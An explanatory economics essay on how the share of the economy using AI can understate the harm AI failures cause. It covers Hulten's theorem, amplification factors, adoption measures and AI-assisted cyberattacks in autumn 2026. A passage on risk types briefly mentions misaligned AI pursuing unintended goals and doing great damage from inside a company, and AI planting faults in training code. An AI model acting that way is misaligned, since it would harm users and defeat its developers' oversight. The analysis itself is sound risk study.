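# When the share of the economy that AI touches understates the harm it can do

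## How the exposure argument works and what it assumes

An exposure argument estimates how much harm a technology can do from the fraction of the economy that uses it. For artificial intelligence (AI), this exposure share is the fraction of output, tasks, firms or decisions that uses AI, depending on the measure. Multiplying it by the fraction of the exposed part that would be lost if the AI failed or misbehaved gives the direct loss. People who make the argument hold that the economy as a whole can lose no more than this. If AI does 5 percent of a country's work by value, and a fault ruins a fifth of that work for a year, the direct loss is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent of the year's output.

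The weak point of the exposure argument is its claim that the total loss is no larger than the direct loss; the multiplication itself is fine. Economists have examined the same claim about oil, subprime mortgages and computer chips, and they know fairly exactly when it holds. Most of the tools for judging the claim about AI come from their work.

### Acemoglu's sum

The best-known calculation of this form about AI concerns benefits. The MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how far AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. He took his inputs from other researchers. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that AI could affect about 20 percent of labour tasks. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of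 such tasks. That leaves about 4.6 percent. Experiments with workers who used AI tools suggested a saving of nearly 30 percent on labour, and since labour makes up about half of costs, Acemoglu arrived at an overall cost saving of 14.4 percent in the affected tasks:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

So productivity rises by no more than 0.66 percent over a decade, or about 0.06 percent a year. Acemoglu thinks this is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. When he allows for harder tasks, where success depends on context and has no objective measure, his estimate falls below 0.53 percent over the decade.

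Acemoglu does not use this calculation to limit harm, and nothing in it does. Turning it into a ceiling on harm would require changing at least the last number, because the 14.4 percent is what a firm saves when AI works, and a fault could destroy the whole value of a task. If the exposed tasks lost all their value, the ceiling would be 4.6 percent of output, seven times the estimated gain. Even that assumes that a botched task does no more damage than the task was worth, which is false of a wrong diagnosis or a wrong dose.

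The 4.6 percent covers work that AI takes over from people or helps them do. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to work that machines already did, on the ground that generative AI affects different tasks, and he leaves out faster science as unlikely to matter within ten years. Critics have called these choices too pessimistic for a forecast of gains. If the figure is used as a ceiling on harm, they also leave out some possible failures. For example, software has long screened card payments for fraud, so the 4.6 percent does not cover an AI fault there. The inputs also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer measures of AI use give different shares.

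Acemoglu discusses harm in a separate part of the paper. Some new products that rely on AI may be bad for the people who use them, and his main example is online manipulation. Drawing on studies of social media, he works through a case in which such products raise GDP by 2 percent while welfare falls by 0.72 percent. Spending on these products adds to GDP whether or not the buyers end up better off. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that Acemoglu has no empirical argument for expecting most new AI goods to be harmful. That objection seems right about the size of the effect, and the 0.72 percent is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. Still, the example shows that a ceiling on lost output is a ceiling on harm only if we assume that the harm takes the form of lost output.

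### Hulten's theorem

Multiplying a share by a saving may look crude, but Acemoglu derives the step from a model, and the result is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains it without algebra. Take an economy in which every producer accepts market prices as given. However complicated its supply chains are, a small change in one producer's productivity moves total output by that change times the producer's sales relative to GDP. In symbols:

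ΔY / Y ≈ (Sᵢ / GDP) × (ΔAᵢ / Aᵢ)

Here Y is total output, Sᵢ is the sales of producer i, and Aᵢ is that producer's productivity, meaning how much it makes from given inputs. Oil sales are normally around 2 percent of GDP, so if oil producers become 1 percent less productive, output falls by about 0.02 percent. When the productivity of several producers changes at once, the effects add up. Applied to losses, this is the exposure argument, except that the formula treats the result as the actual loss and the exposure argument treats it as the maximum.

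Surprisingly, the loss does not depend on who uses the oil or what they could use instead. Every buyer goes on buying oil until one more barrel is worth just what it costs, so at the margin a barrel is worth the same to an airline as to a farmer, and the loss is the same whichever of them goes short. That loss is the missing barrels times the price, which is 1 percent of oil sales. Afterwards, some workers move into drilling and some freight moves to rail. In an efficient economy these shifts add almost nothing when the change is small, because each worker and each machine was already earning as much as it could have earned elsewhere.

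The weight in the formula is sales, not value added. A refinery might have sales of 4 percent of GDP, of which 3 points are the cost of the crude oil it buys and 1 point is value added. If it gets 1 percent less fuel from the same crude, the economy has wasted crude as well as refining, and it loses 0.04 percent of GDP, not 0.01. An analyst who measures exposure to AI by value added can therefore be wrong by a factor of several, even before any failure spreads.

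Baqaee also explains that the theorem holds only for small changes. A large loss of something hard to replace drives up its share of spending, so the share measured beforehand understates the harm.

The argument assumes that markets are efficient. Where a firm charges well above cost, or a tax or a lack of credit keeps buyers away, an extra unit is worth more to customers than it costs to make. Sales then no longer measure what the economy loses, and shifting workers and money between firms can itself help or hurt. Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg find a gap of this kind in long-run calculations generally, because capital earns its owners more than its upkeep costs. In the United States, capital income is around 35 percent of GDP and investment around 20 percent. In their model of a US trade war, consumption can fall by 2.6 percent when they let the capital stock shrink, compared with 0.6 percent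 when they hold it fixed.

Production also has to adjust smoothly, with no jumps when a firm opens or closes. Baqaee and other colleagues tested this with data on Belgian manufacturers. If the theorem's assumptions held, losing a supplier would not change a customer's unit costs. But each 1 percent of suppliers lost raised those costs by around 0.3 percent.

The theorem also assumes that the economy has had time to adjust, because it compares an economy that has settled before the change with one that has settled after it. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model the period in between, before factories can find other suppliers and before price changes redirect scarce goods to their most valuable uses. Their example is the integrated circuit market, worth about $500 billion. A 5 percent fall in productivity there costs about $25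 billion in the long run, as Hulten's theorem implies. In the short run, a 5 percent shortage of circuits stops production of 5 percent of the final goods that depend on them. All the goods that depend on circuits are worth around $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion.

Many AI faults would meet these conditions closely enough for the theorem to be useful. If a widely used model gives slightly worse answers for a month, each user loses a little, and the sum of those losses is a fair estimate of the total loss to the economy. But the failures people worry about are mostly sudden and large, and the theorem does not justify a ceiling on the losses they cause.

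### People who have limited harm this way

A clear example comes from August 2007, when many Americans had fallen behind on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. Ben Stein, a New York Times columnist, thought investors were panicking over very little. *The Tiny Subprime Loss Argument* (Peel, 2007) reproduces his reasoning. Mortgages in the United States totaled roughly $10.4 trillion, and a little over 13 percent of that, about $1.35 trillion, was subprime. About 5 percent of the subprime loans, or $67 billion, were in foreclosure, and Stein expected about half of that to be lost. The loss would then be $33 to $34 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent of a $14 trillion economy.

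Each of Stein's figures was reasonable when he wrote. A reply in The American Prospect disputed the boundary he had drawn. Stein had counted only the loans in foreclosure that summer as exposed, but the cause of the trouble affected many more loans. Subprime borrowers were defaulting because their houses had become worth less than their loans, and the same fall in prices was already pushing up defaults among borrowers with better credit.

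Officials also played the problem down, but on different grounds. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress that the effect on the broader economy seemed "likely to be contained", though he added that the situation needed watching (Fox News, *Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke Says Mortgage Troubles Warrant Close Watching*). Two months later, in *The subprime mortgage market*, Bernanke (2007) said he did not expect "significant spillovers" to the rest of the economy or the financial system. Figures in the speech allow a calculation like Stein's. Subprime loans with adjustable rates were about 9 percent of first mortgages, and about 11 percent of those loans were in serious arrears, so the loans in arrears made up about 1 percent of all first mortgages.

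Bernanke considered how the trouble might spread, so he was not making the exposure argument. He judged that it was unlikely to spread far because most homeowners had plenty of equity, jobs and incomes were growing, and most of the troubled lenders were not federally insured banks. He was wrong. In testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Bernanke (2010) said that the losses investors expected on subprime loans were too small, relative to the world's financial markets, to explain so large a crisis. He attributed its severity mainly to weaknesses already present in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and unstable short-term funding.

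Climate economics has a milder case. Nordhaus (1991), in *To Slow or Not to Slow*, weighed the cost of cutting greenhouse gases against the damage from warming. He assumed that the world economy of the mid-21st century would look like the American economy of his own day, in which agriculture plays a minor part, and he considered cases where warming costs a quarter of a percent, 1 percent or 2 percent of world output. The small farm sector has the same role in this argument as a small exposure share has in the argument about AI. Nordhaus acknowledged that he had little evidence on damage, writing that "we know little about the shape of the damage function". Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*, kept his framework but assumed that warming damages growth itself and that damage rises more steeply as the world warms. They concluded that the framework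 supports deep cuts in emissions. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) is a harsher critique that challenges the empirical estimates themselves.

Clear examples about AI are harder to find, and the closest is again an argument about gains. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on growth forecasts, judges that sceptics of a large effect on GDP have the stronger case so far, partly because US Census Bureau data put AI implementation below 10 percent in most sectors. The commentary infers small benefits from low adoption. It does not infer small damage as well, but a reader could easily take that step without noticing.

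### Summers's objection

The best-known reply to this reasoning came from the economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, at the *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* in November 2013 (Summers 2013). He asked his audience to imagine a power failure. Some economists, he said, would explain that "electricity was only 4% of the economy", so losing 80 percent of it could not reduce output by more than about 3 percent (0.04 × 0.80 is 3.2 percent). Everyone else would see that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy". He was comparing this to the financial crisis, in which the flow of credit had failed somewhat as a power grid does.

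The electricity example is a valid counterexample to the claim that an input's share of spending limits the harm from losing it. The shock is large and sudden and no substitute is at hand, so a share measured in normal times is almost no guide to the loss. But the example is a thought experiment, and it doesn't establish which other inputs behave like electricity. Whether AI does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how it is used. A copywriter can still write copy when a chatbot is down, but a firm that let its copywriters go two years ago would have more difficulty.

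In the same speech, though, Summers said he would expect a lot of catching up once the power came back. Firms would rebuild the stocks they had run down, and output for a while would be higher than it would otherwise have been. The loss over a full year can therefore be smaller than the enormous loss in the week of the failure suggests. Summers was puzzled that this catching up had not happened in the years after 2009.

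### What the argument gets right

Exposure shares are still useful. Small disturbances are far more common than large ones, and for small disturbances in reasonably competitive markets the share is a close estimate of the harm. It can even be too high, as Elliott and Jackson point out, because producers change their mix of inputs to avoid whatever has become scarce. Bernanke noted in his 2010 testimony that world stock markets quite often lose as much in a single day as all the subprime losses up to that time. Nearly all of those days pass without a crisis, so in 2007 most past experience supported the expectation that a loss of that size would be absorbed.

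The exposure argument is strongest as a check on forecasts of harm. Without a rule like this, anyone can turn a modest fault into a catastrophe by pointing out that everything is connected to everything else. Baqaee infers from Hulten's theorem that if anything other than the sales share matters, one of the theorem's conditions has failed, and the analyst has to find out which one and by how much. If a forecaster starts from a direct loss of 0.5 percent of output and ends at 20 percent, it is fair to ask where the factor of 40 came from.

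### The amplification factor

That multiplier is the amplification factor: the total loss divided by the direct loss. With it, the sum becomes

total loss = exposure share × loss in the exposed part × amplification factor

The exposure argument is right when the factor is 1, understates the harm when the factor is above 1, and overstates it when the factor is below 1. In the chip example, the long-run factor is 1 and the short-run factor is 10. The 10 is the model's upper bound, which applies when the shortage hits every producer of a chip and buyers cannot buy elsewhere. Elliott and Jackson also cite a measured case, from work by Carvalho and colleagues on the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Damage inside the stricken area reduced national growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the total effect, including shortages that spread along supply chains, was about 0.47 points, so the factor was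 at least about 4.7. An outage that lasts an afternoon would have a factor below 1 if staff cleared the backlog the next morning.

The definition works only if the direct loss in its denominator is measured correctly. The total and direct losses have to cover the same period and use the same unit. The direct loss also has to be the one that would have occurred without any spreading, which is seldom the figure recorded afterwards. Bernanke notes that subprime losses would have been much smaller if the crisis had not damaged the economy and house prices. Dividing the total cost of that crisis by the final subprime losses therefore gives a factor that is too small.

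Judging an exposure argument about AI then consists of a series of checks. The first two concern the exposure share, and the rest concern the factor.

1. Measure how much of the economy AI touches, and say on which measure.
2. Ask whether the harm depends on wide use at all. A single user can do some kinds of damage, and for those the share is beside the point.
3. Find out whether people can replace the part that fails, and how quickly.
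4. Find out who bears the losses and how much they have borrowed, since a loss that a well-funded firm absorbs can force an indebted one to sell assets or stop lending.
5. Count how many users depend on the same models and suppliers, so that one fault hits them together.
6. Ask whether each round of losses causes another, and whether the later rounds are smaller or larger.
7. Look for whatever limits or reverses the damage, such as spare capacity, public rescue or the catching up that Summers described.

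## Measuring how much of the economy AI touches

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 19.95 percent of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reported. For most harms, this is the wrong number to use in an exposure argument, because it counts every firm that uses at least one AI technology equally. A bank that approves loans with AI counts the same as a furniture maker where one employee drafts job advertisements with a chatbot.

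Researchers also count the tasks AI could do, the tasks people use it for, the money that goes into it and the decisions it makes. The results differ so much that the choice of measure can affect the final result more than any later step in the calculation.

### Tasks

In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks that make up American jobs. A task scored 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least double the speed of the work by itself. It scored 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Acemoglu started from these ratings to calculate his 4.6 percent figure. The ratings describe the models of early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, since current models can work on their own for hours.

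For its more recent *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked its users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. About 9,700 users answered. Their estimates tended to be higher in occupations with higher 2023 ratings, but were generally lower than those ratings. More than a third of the users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These users are far from typical, since about 30 percent have computer or mathematical jobs, which make up 4 percent of American employment.

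Estimates of what AI could do help show how far it may spread, but they are a poor guide to what an AI failure would disrupt today, because a failure does no direct damage to tasks that people still do without AI.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, from early 2026, measures actual use with a score called observed exposure. Across about 800 occupations, the researchers counted a task as covered if the 2023 ratings called it feasible and enough people used Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude does with little human input and half weight to tasks where it assists a person. They then averaged the tasks in each job, weighted by the time workers spend on them. Observed exposure was 33 percent in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 94 percent on the 2023 ratings. Computer programmers scored 75 percent, while 30 percent of all workers, including cooks and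 bartenders, were in jobs that scored zero. Authorizing drug refills is one task that contributes to the gap between the two measures. It has the top feasibility rating, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

Observed exposure understates total AI use because it covers only one company's products. It also leaves out any task that scored 0 in 2023, though such tasks made up only 3 percent of Claude's use. Assistance gets half weight by convention, but a nurse who accepts every AI suggestion is as exposed to a bad one as if the AI had acted alone.

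In its January 2026 index, Anthropic also weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them. That makes sense in a study of which jobs AI can do, but a study of harm should give more weight, not less, to tasks that people give to AI and that AI often gets wrong.

### Firms

Surveys of firms are more up to date, and the numbers are rising fast. The EU share was only 7.7 percent in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Several national offices have since published figures for 2026:

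- In Germany 37 percent of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26 percent in 2025 (Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)).
- In Finland the share is 55 percent, up 17 percentage points (Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026)).
- In Latvia it is 18.5 percent, up 6.3 points (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026)).

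So 20 percent is very probably out of date for the EU as a whole.

The wording of the survey question affects the measured share of firms using AI about as much as a year of growth does. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the US Census Bureau used to ask firms only whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10 percent said they had. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

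Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In Europe, Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports a Eurobarometer survey that found 42 percent of small and medium-sized firms using AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns or monitors work). That is twice Eurostat's figure, but the survey is more recent and uses a wider definition.

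A count of firms gives a small workshop the same weight as a national bank, and large firms use AI much more. In Latvia, 62.9 percent of large firms use AI, compared with 15.3 percent of small ones, and the overall figure is close to the second because most firms are small. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, finds a share of 40.7 percent among American firms with at least 250 employees. Weighting each firm by its number of employees corrects for differences in size. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The weighted figure can overstate AI use, because it includes every worker at a firm where only a few may use it.

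The table sets the American figures side by side. The last two rows pool the United States with Britain, Germany and Australia.

| What the figure counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in computer and mathematical jobs that AI could speed up | 94% | 2023 ratings | Anthropic |
| Tasks in the same jobs for which people use Claude | 33% | early 2026 | Anthropic |
| Firms using AI to produce goods and services | about 10% | late 2025 | Tabarrok |
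| Firms using AI in any business function | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
| The same, all firms weighted by employment | 32% | late 2025–early 2026 | The Culled Criterion |
| Firms whose executives report active use | 69% | early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Executives' working time spent using AI | about 4% | early 2026 | calculated from Yotzov and colleagues |

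### Spending and decisions

There is no settled figure for AI spending as a share of GDP in 2026, partly because "AI spending" can mean either what users pay for AI or what companies invest in building it. National accounts spread both over construction, computer equipment, software and business services. The AI companies also finance one another, and the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on chips, $10 billion of sales appear in the accounts before any outside customer has paid for anything.

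Even an exact figure for what users pay would be a weak measure of dependence. A clinic might pay a few hundred euros a month for software that schedules all its appointments. Summers pointed out the same problem with electricity's 4 percent.

There is even less data on decisions, and nobody appears to publish the share of an economy's decisions that AI makes or shapes. The closest evidence is Anthropic's rating of how much people leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, score on average 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats. About two thirds of the difference arises because people hand over more of the same kind of work. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. These ratings describe conversations with one product, so they can show where people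 delegate more but cannot be turned into a share of decisions. An analyst who needs that share has to estimate it for one firm or industry at a time, by listing the decisions and finding out who or what makes them.

### Exposure through other firms

All these figures measure direct use. A firm can also depend on AI that someone else uses, often without knowing it. A bakery owner may tell the Census Bureau that the business uses no AI, even though its payroll service, card processor and flour wholesaler all use it.

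*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), examines this indirect exposure for banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper finds that financial firms are exposed in two ways besides their own use of AI. They lend to and invest in companies whose business AI is changing, and they rely on a small group of companies for AI models and cloud computing. Suppose a bank that doesn't use AI has lent to a call-centre operator. The bank may lose money on the loan if the operator's customers switch to chatbots, or if the operator has itself switched to chatbots and they fail.

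The ECB researchers built an indicator of which companies face opportunities or risks from AI and found that a sizeable share do, mainly in information technology and finance. They caution that surveys of AI use are not directly comparable, because their definitions, questions and the firms surveyed differ.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much indirect exposure can add. Suppose each firm has a 20 percent chance of using AI, and each depends on five suppliers chosen at random. The chance that neither a firm nor any of its suppliers uses AI is

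0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

so AI touches about 74 percent of firms. With Germany's 37 percent the result is 94 percent. Real suppliers are not a random selection. They are often large firms, which are more likely to use AI, and that pushes the true figure up. But firms that use AI may also buy mostly from each other, which would leave more of the others untouched.

A figure like 74 percent also overstates the danger because most of these links would pass on little damage. If the wholesaler's planning software fails, a clerk can call the bakery and ask how much flour it needs. Indirect exposure should count only for customers that would lose output, and only for as long as they would lose it.

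### Weighting decisions by consequence

Decisions differ enormously in what depends on them, so a simple count can mislead even when it is exact. A better measure weights each decision by the loss that would follow if it went wrong. Writing vᵢ for that loss in decision i,

weighted share = (sum of vᵢ over AI's decisions) ÷ (sum of vᵢ over all decisions)

Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year, most of them about small matters such as waiving a late fee. AI makes the 20,000 loan approvals, which are 2 percent of the total. If every decision went wrong, the lender would lose €1 billion, and €400 million of that would come from the loans. AI's share is therefore 40 percent when decisions are weighted by the possible loss. The average AI decision has €20,000 at stake, compared with about €612 for the average staff decision.

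Suppose a fault makes the AI get 5 percent of its decisions wrong. An analyst who goes by the count expects a loss of 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent of the total at stake, which is €1 million. The weighted share gives 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 percent, which is €20 million. The second estimate is right, since the fault produces 1,000 bad loans that cost €20,000 each. The factor of 20 between the two estimates comes entirely from measuring the direct loss badly, not from amplification, since nothing has spread to other firms.

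Weighting decisions by how much depends on them can also make measured exposure smaller. An email provider's spam filter may make more decisions in a day than all the provider's staff make in a year, but very little depends on most of them.

Each decision's weight should be the loss if the decision is wrong, which can be much smaller than the sum of money involved. If a borrower stops paying a €300,000 mortgage and the lender can sell the house for €270,000, the lender loses about €30,000. The calculation assumes that the AI is as likely to err on a large loan as on a small one. The expected loss is lower if staff recheck every large loan, and higher if the fault mostly affects unusual applications and those tend to be large.

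AI also shapes some decisions that a person makes. Suppose AI drafts recommendations for another group of decisions, which carry 30 percent of the value at stake, and staff catch two thirds of the bad recommendations. The third they miss adds 10 points to AI's weighted share, raising it from 40 to 50 percent. The share that staff actually catch needs to be measured, for example by slipping known mistakes into their work.

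The amount of AI activity is only a rough guide to its consequences. Anthropic finds that Claude generally processes more text in tasks that belong to better-paid occupations, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks involve about a twentieth as much text. A consequential question, such as one about a drug dose, can be very short. A firm's own records of refunds, insurance claims and written-off loans are a better source of weights.

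### Matching the measure to the harm

The rule is to count whatever would have to fail, be wrong or lose value for the harm to happen.

For an outage, the measure should be the output firms could not produce while the AI was down, including output lost because a supplier was down. The share of firms that use AI is usually far too high for this purpose, because it counts a firm whose executives use a chatbot for 1.5 hours a week, and could wait until the next day, the same as an online shop whose AI handles every order. The measure also has to specify how long the outage lasts, because a share that is right for an hour will be too low for a month.

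When the concern is wrong output, the right measure is the share of decisions that AI influences, weighted by their consequences. Adoption rates and hours of use are poor substitutes. AI that keeps running can do more damage than AI that stops, because people continue to act on its wrong answers.

Investment losses depend much more on who owns the shares and debts of AI companies than on how widely AI is used. A country where nobody used AI could still lose a great deal if its pension funds owned those shares. The ECB notes that current valuations rest on very ambitious earnings expectations and that AI firms are taking on more debt. It judges that euro area banks are not materially exposed to a fall in AI-related assets directly, but could suffer through their links with other financial firms.

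### Two common errors

People often make the mistake of using a narrow measure because it is the one available. The figure available in October 2025 was that about 10 percent of American firms used AI, but it counted only AI used to produce goods and services. When the Census Bureau asked about all business functions a month later, the share was nearly twice as high. A quick way to check a measure is to imagine that everyone it counts switched off their AI. If the feared harm could still happen, the measure is too narrow.

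The opposite error is to start from a broad measure that already includes indirect effects and then multiply it to account for them again. Suppose firms that cannot work without AI produce 10 percent of output, and firms that cannot work without those firms produce another 15 percent. An AI outage that stops them all for a day removes 25 percent of that day's output. The direct loss is 10 percent, so the amplification factor is 2.5. An analyst who multiplies a 25 percent exposure share by 2.5 gets 62.5 percent, which counts the dependent firms twice. An analyst can start from either share, but a factor applied to the broad one must cover only losses beyond the 25 percent.

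## Checking whether the harm depends on wide use

An exposure argument works only for harms that grow roughly in proportion to use, so an analyst should check for this before using the exposure share to scale an estimate of harm. If every company in Japan had switched off its AI in September 2026, criminals with AI tools could still have broken into those companies' computers and copied their customers' data. Losses would have been about the same even though the exposure share would have been zero.

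Harm can depend on how widely AI is used even when the victims do not use it themselves. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian, or a bank's software may wrongly reject a borrower's application, when neither person has ever used a chatbot. Twice as many such cars or automated decisions would do about twice the damage, so a share measured among the operators works well for these harms. It fails for cyberattacks, because their damage depends on how many people attack and how well everyone else is defended.

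Lists of AI risks usually sort them by cause, which is only a rough guide to how widely AI must be used to cause the harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of complex social systems. Misuse can cause harm even with very few users. Grey and Segerie note that one motivated person with AI might accomplish what used to take a team of experts, and give biological weapons as an example. But students who hand in chatbot-written essays are also misusing AI, and that harm grows with use. Misalignment could mean one capable system doing great damage from inside a single company, or a mild fault repeated in millions of conversations.

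*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) addresses adoption more directly. One of its four levels of systemic risk explicitly requires the "pervasive adoption" of a single model or platform. Another covers AI inside institutions such as police forces, where it may have very few users. A biased program that directs one police department's patrols affects a whole city. The exposure argument can still account for that case if the share is weighted by consequence, because the decisions at stake are the department's own.

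### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post published on 24 November by three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that organisations in several sectors had suffered anything from outages to compromised systems. The change seems to have come quickly. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He reported much the same on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

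The NCSC's warning did not include a count, but Japan has a count of personal data leaks because companies there must report them to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery. The commission's figures appear in *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, and in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily averages are calculated from these figures.

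| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Between April and mid-October the leaks affected about 260 million people, twice Japan's population, though that total counts many people more than once. It also excludes leaks at financial and telecommunications firms. Most incidents were fairly small, with 588 of the 830 in October affecting fewer than 100,000 people each. But six since April affected more than 10 million each, four of them in the first 16 days of October.

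It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches as probably AI-assisted, but this is an inference, and the commission's figures do not separate those breaches from the rest. Companies file the reports, so one attack on a shared supplier can add many reports to the total. The timing fits what the NCSC saw in Britain, and AI is a plausible cause of a good part of the increase, but the evidence does not support attributing all 830 reports to it.

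A simple formula shows why the exposure share is no help here:

expected loss = attacks × share that succeed × victims per success × loss per victim

None of the four numbers is the fraction of the economy that uses AI. AI mainly raises the first, by making attacks faster and cheaper. If attackers try five times as often for the same money, and defenders close enough gaps to halve the success rate, losses still rise by a factor of 2.5. The attackers are too few to show up in a survey of firms. Johnson reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI.

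The NCSC thinks companies can still defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that its officials wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The attacks also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect, though the agency warns that this may not last. This is good evidence against forecasts of unstoppable attacks, but it does not support the exposure argument, because a successful attack does as much harm through an old weakness as through a new one. According to the NCSC, AI changes how long a company can neglect basic security without being harmed.

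A share can still be useful if it measures vulnerability instead of AI use. The relevant figure is the share of output that comes from organisations that attackers can reach and that have left known weaknesses open, including weaknesses at their suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that attackers broke into KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, on 13 November, and that the resulting breaches affected about 2,200 companies. None of these companies needed to use AI to be affected. The article also cites a private survey that counted fewer than 10 breaches a month at firms providing cloud services to businesses until the summer, and 52 in November, about a fifth of all the breaches in the survey.

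Wider use of AI by honest firms could reduce this kind of harm if they used it to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers exploited them. It could also increase the harm, since each new AI tool with access to company data gives attackers another target. Either way, the loss is not proportional to the exposure share.

### AI research done by AI

A harm can also depend on a small industry whose products affect everything else. AI research is the obvious candidate. If the world spent $100 billion a year on it, that would be less than 0.1 percent of world output, yet the research determines how capable everyone's AI is and how soon it improves.

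AI systems now help with AI research by writing code, running experiments and looking for more efficient methods. If this makes the next systems better, those can help more, and progress may speed up. Much of that progress would be welcome, but it could also give attackers better tools sooner and leave everyone else less time to prepare. AI could also introduce a fault into the code or data that a company uses to train its next model, and the fault would then reach all of that model's users. The harm would start in the small research sector, but the amount of harm would still depend on how widely people use the finished model.

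Early measurements show that a large gain on one part of the work may not speed up the whole by as much. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving algorithms, had made one important calculation in training its Gemini models 23 percent faster. Total training time fell by 1 percent, because the calculation was only a small part of the job.

The same arithmetic applies to research as a whole. Suppose half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 of its old time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the speed. Some people expect limited computing power for experiments to keep holding research back in this way. People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that better AI researchers would choose more informative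 experiments and run them on smaller models, so the waiting would shrink too.

The data do not settle the dispute. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used figures from leading AI companies to estimate how far research effort can replace computing power. Their basic estimate was that the two substitute for each other fairly easily, which favours acceleration. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they found almost no substitution, which favours the bottleneck view. This study and the AlphaEvolve result both describe research with much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about how bottlenecks work than about how fast progress is now.

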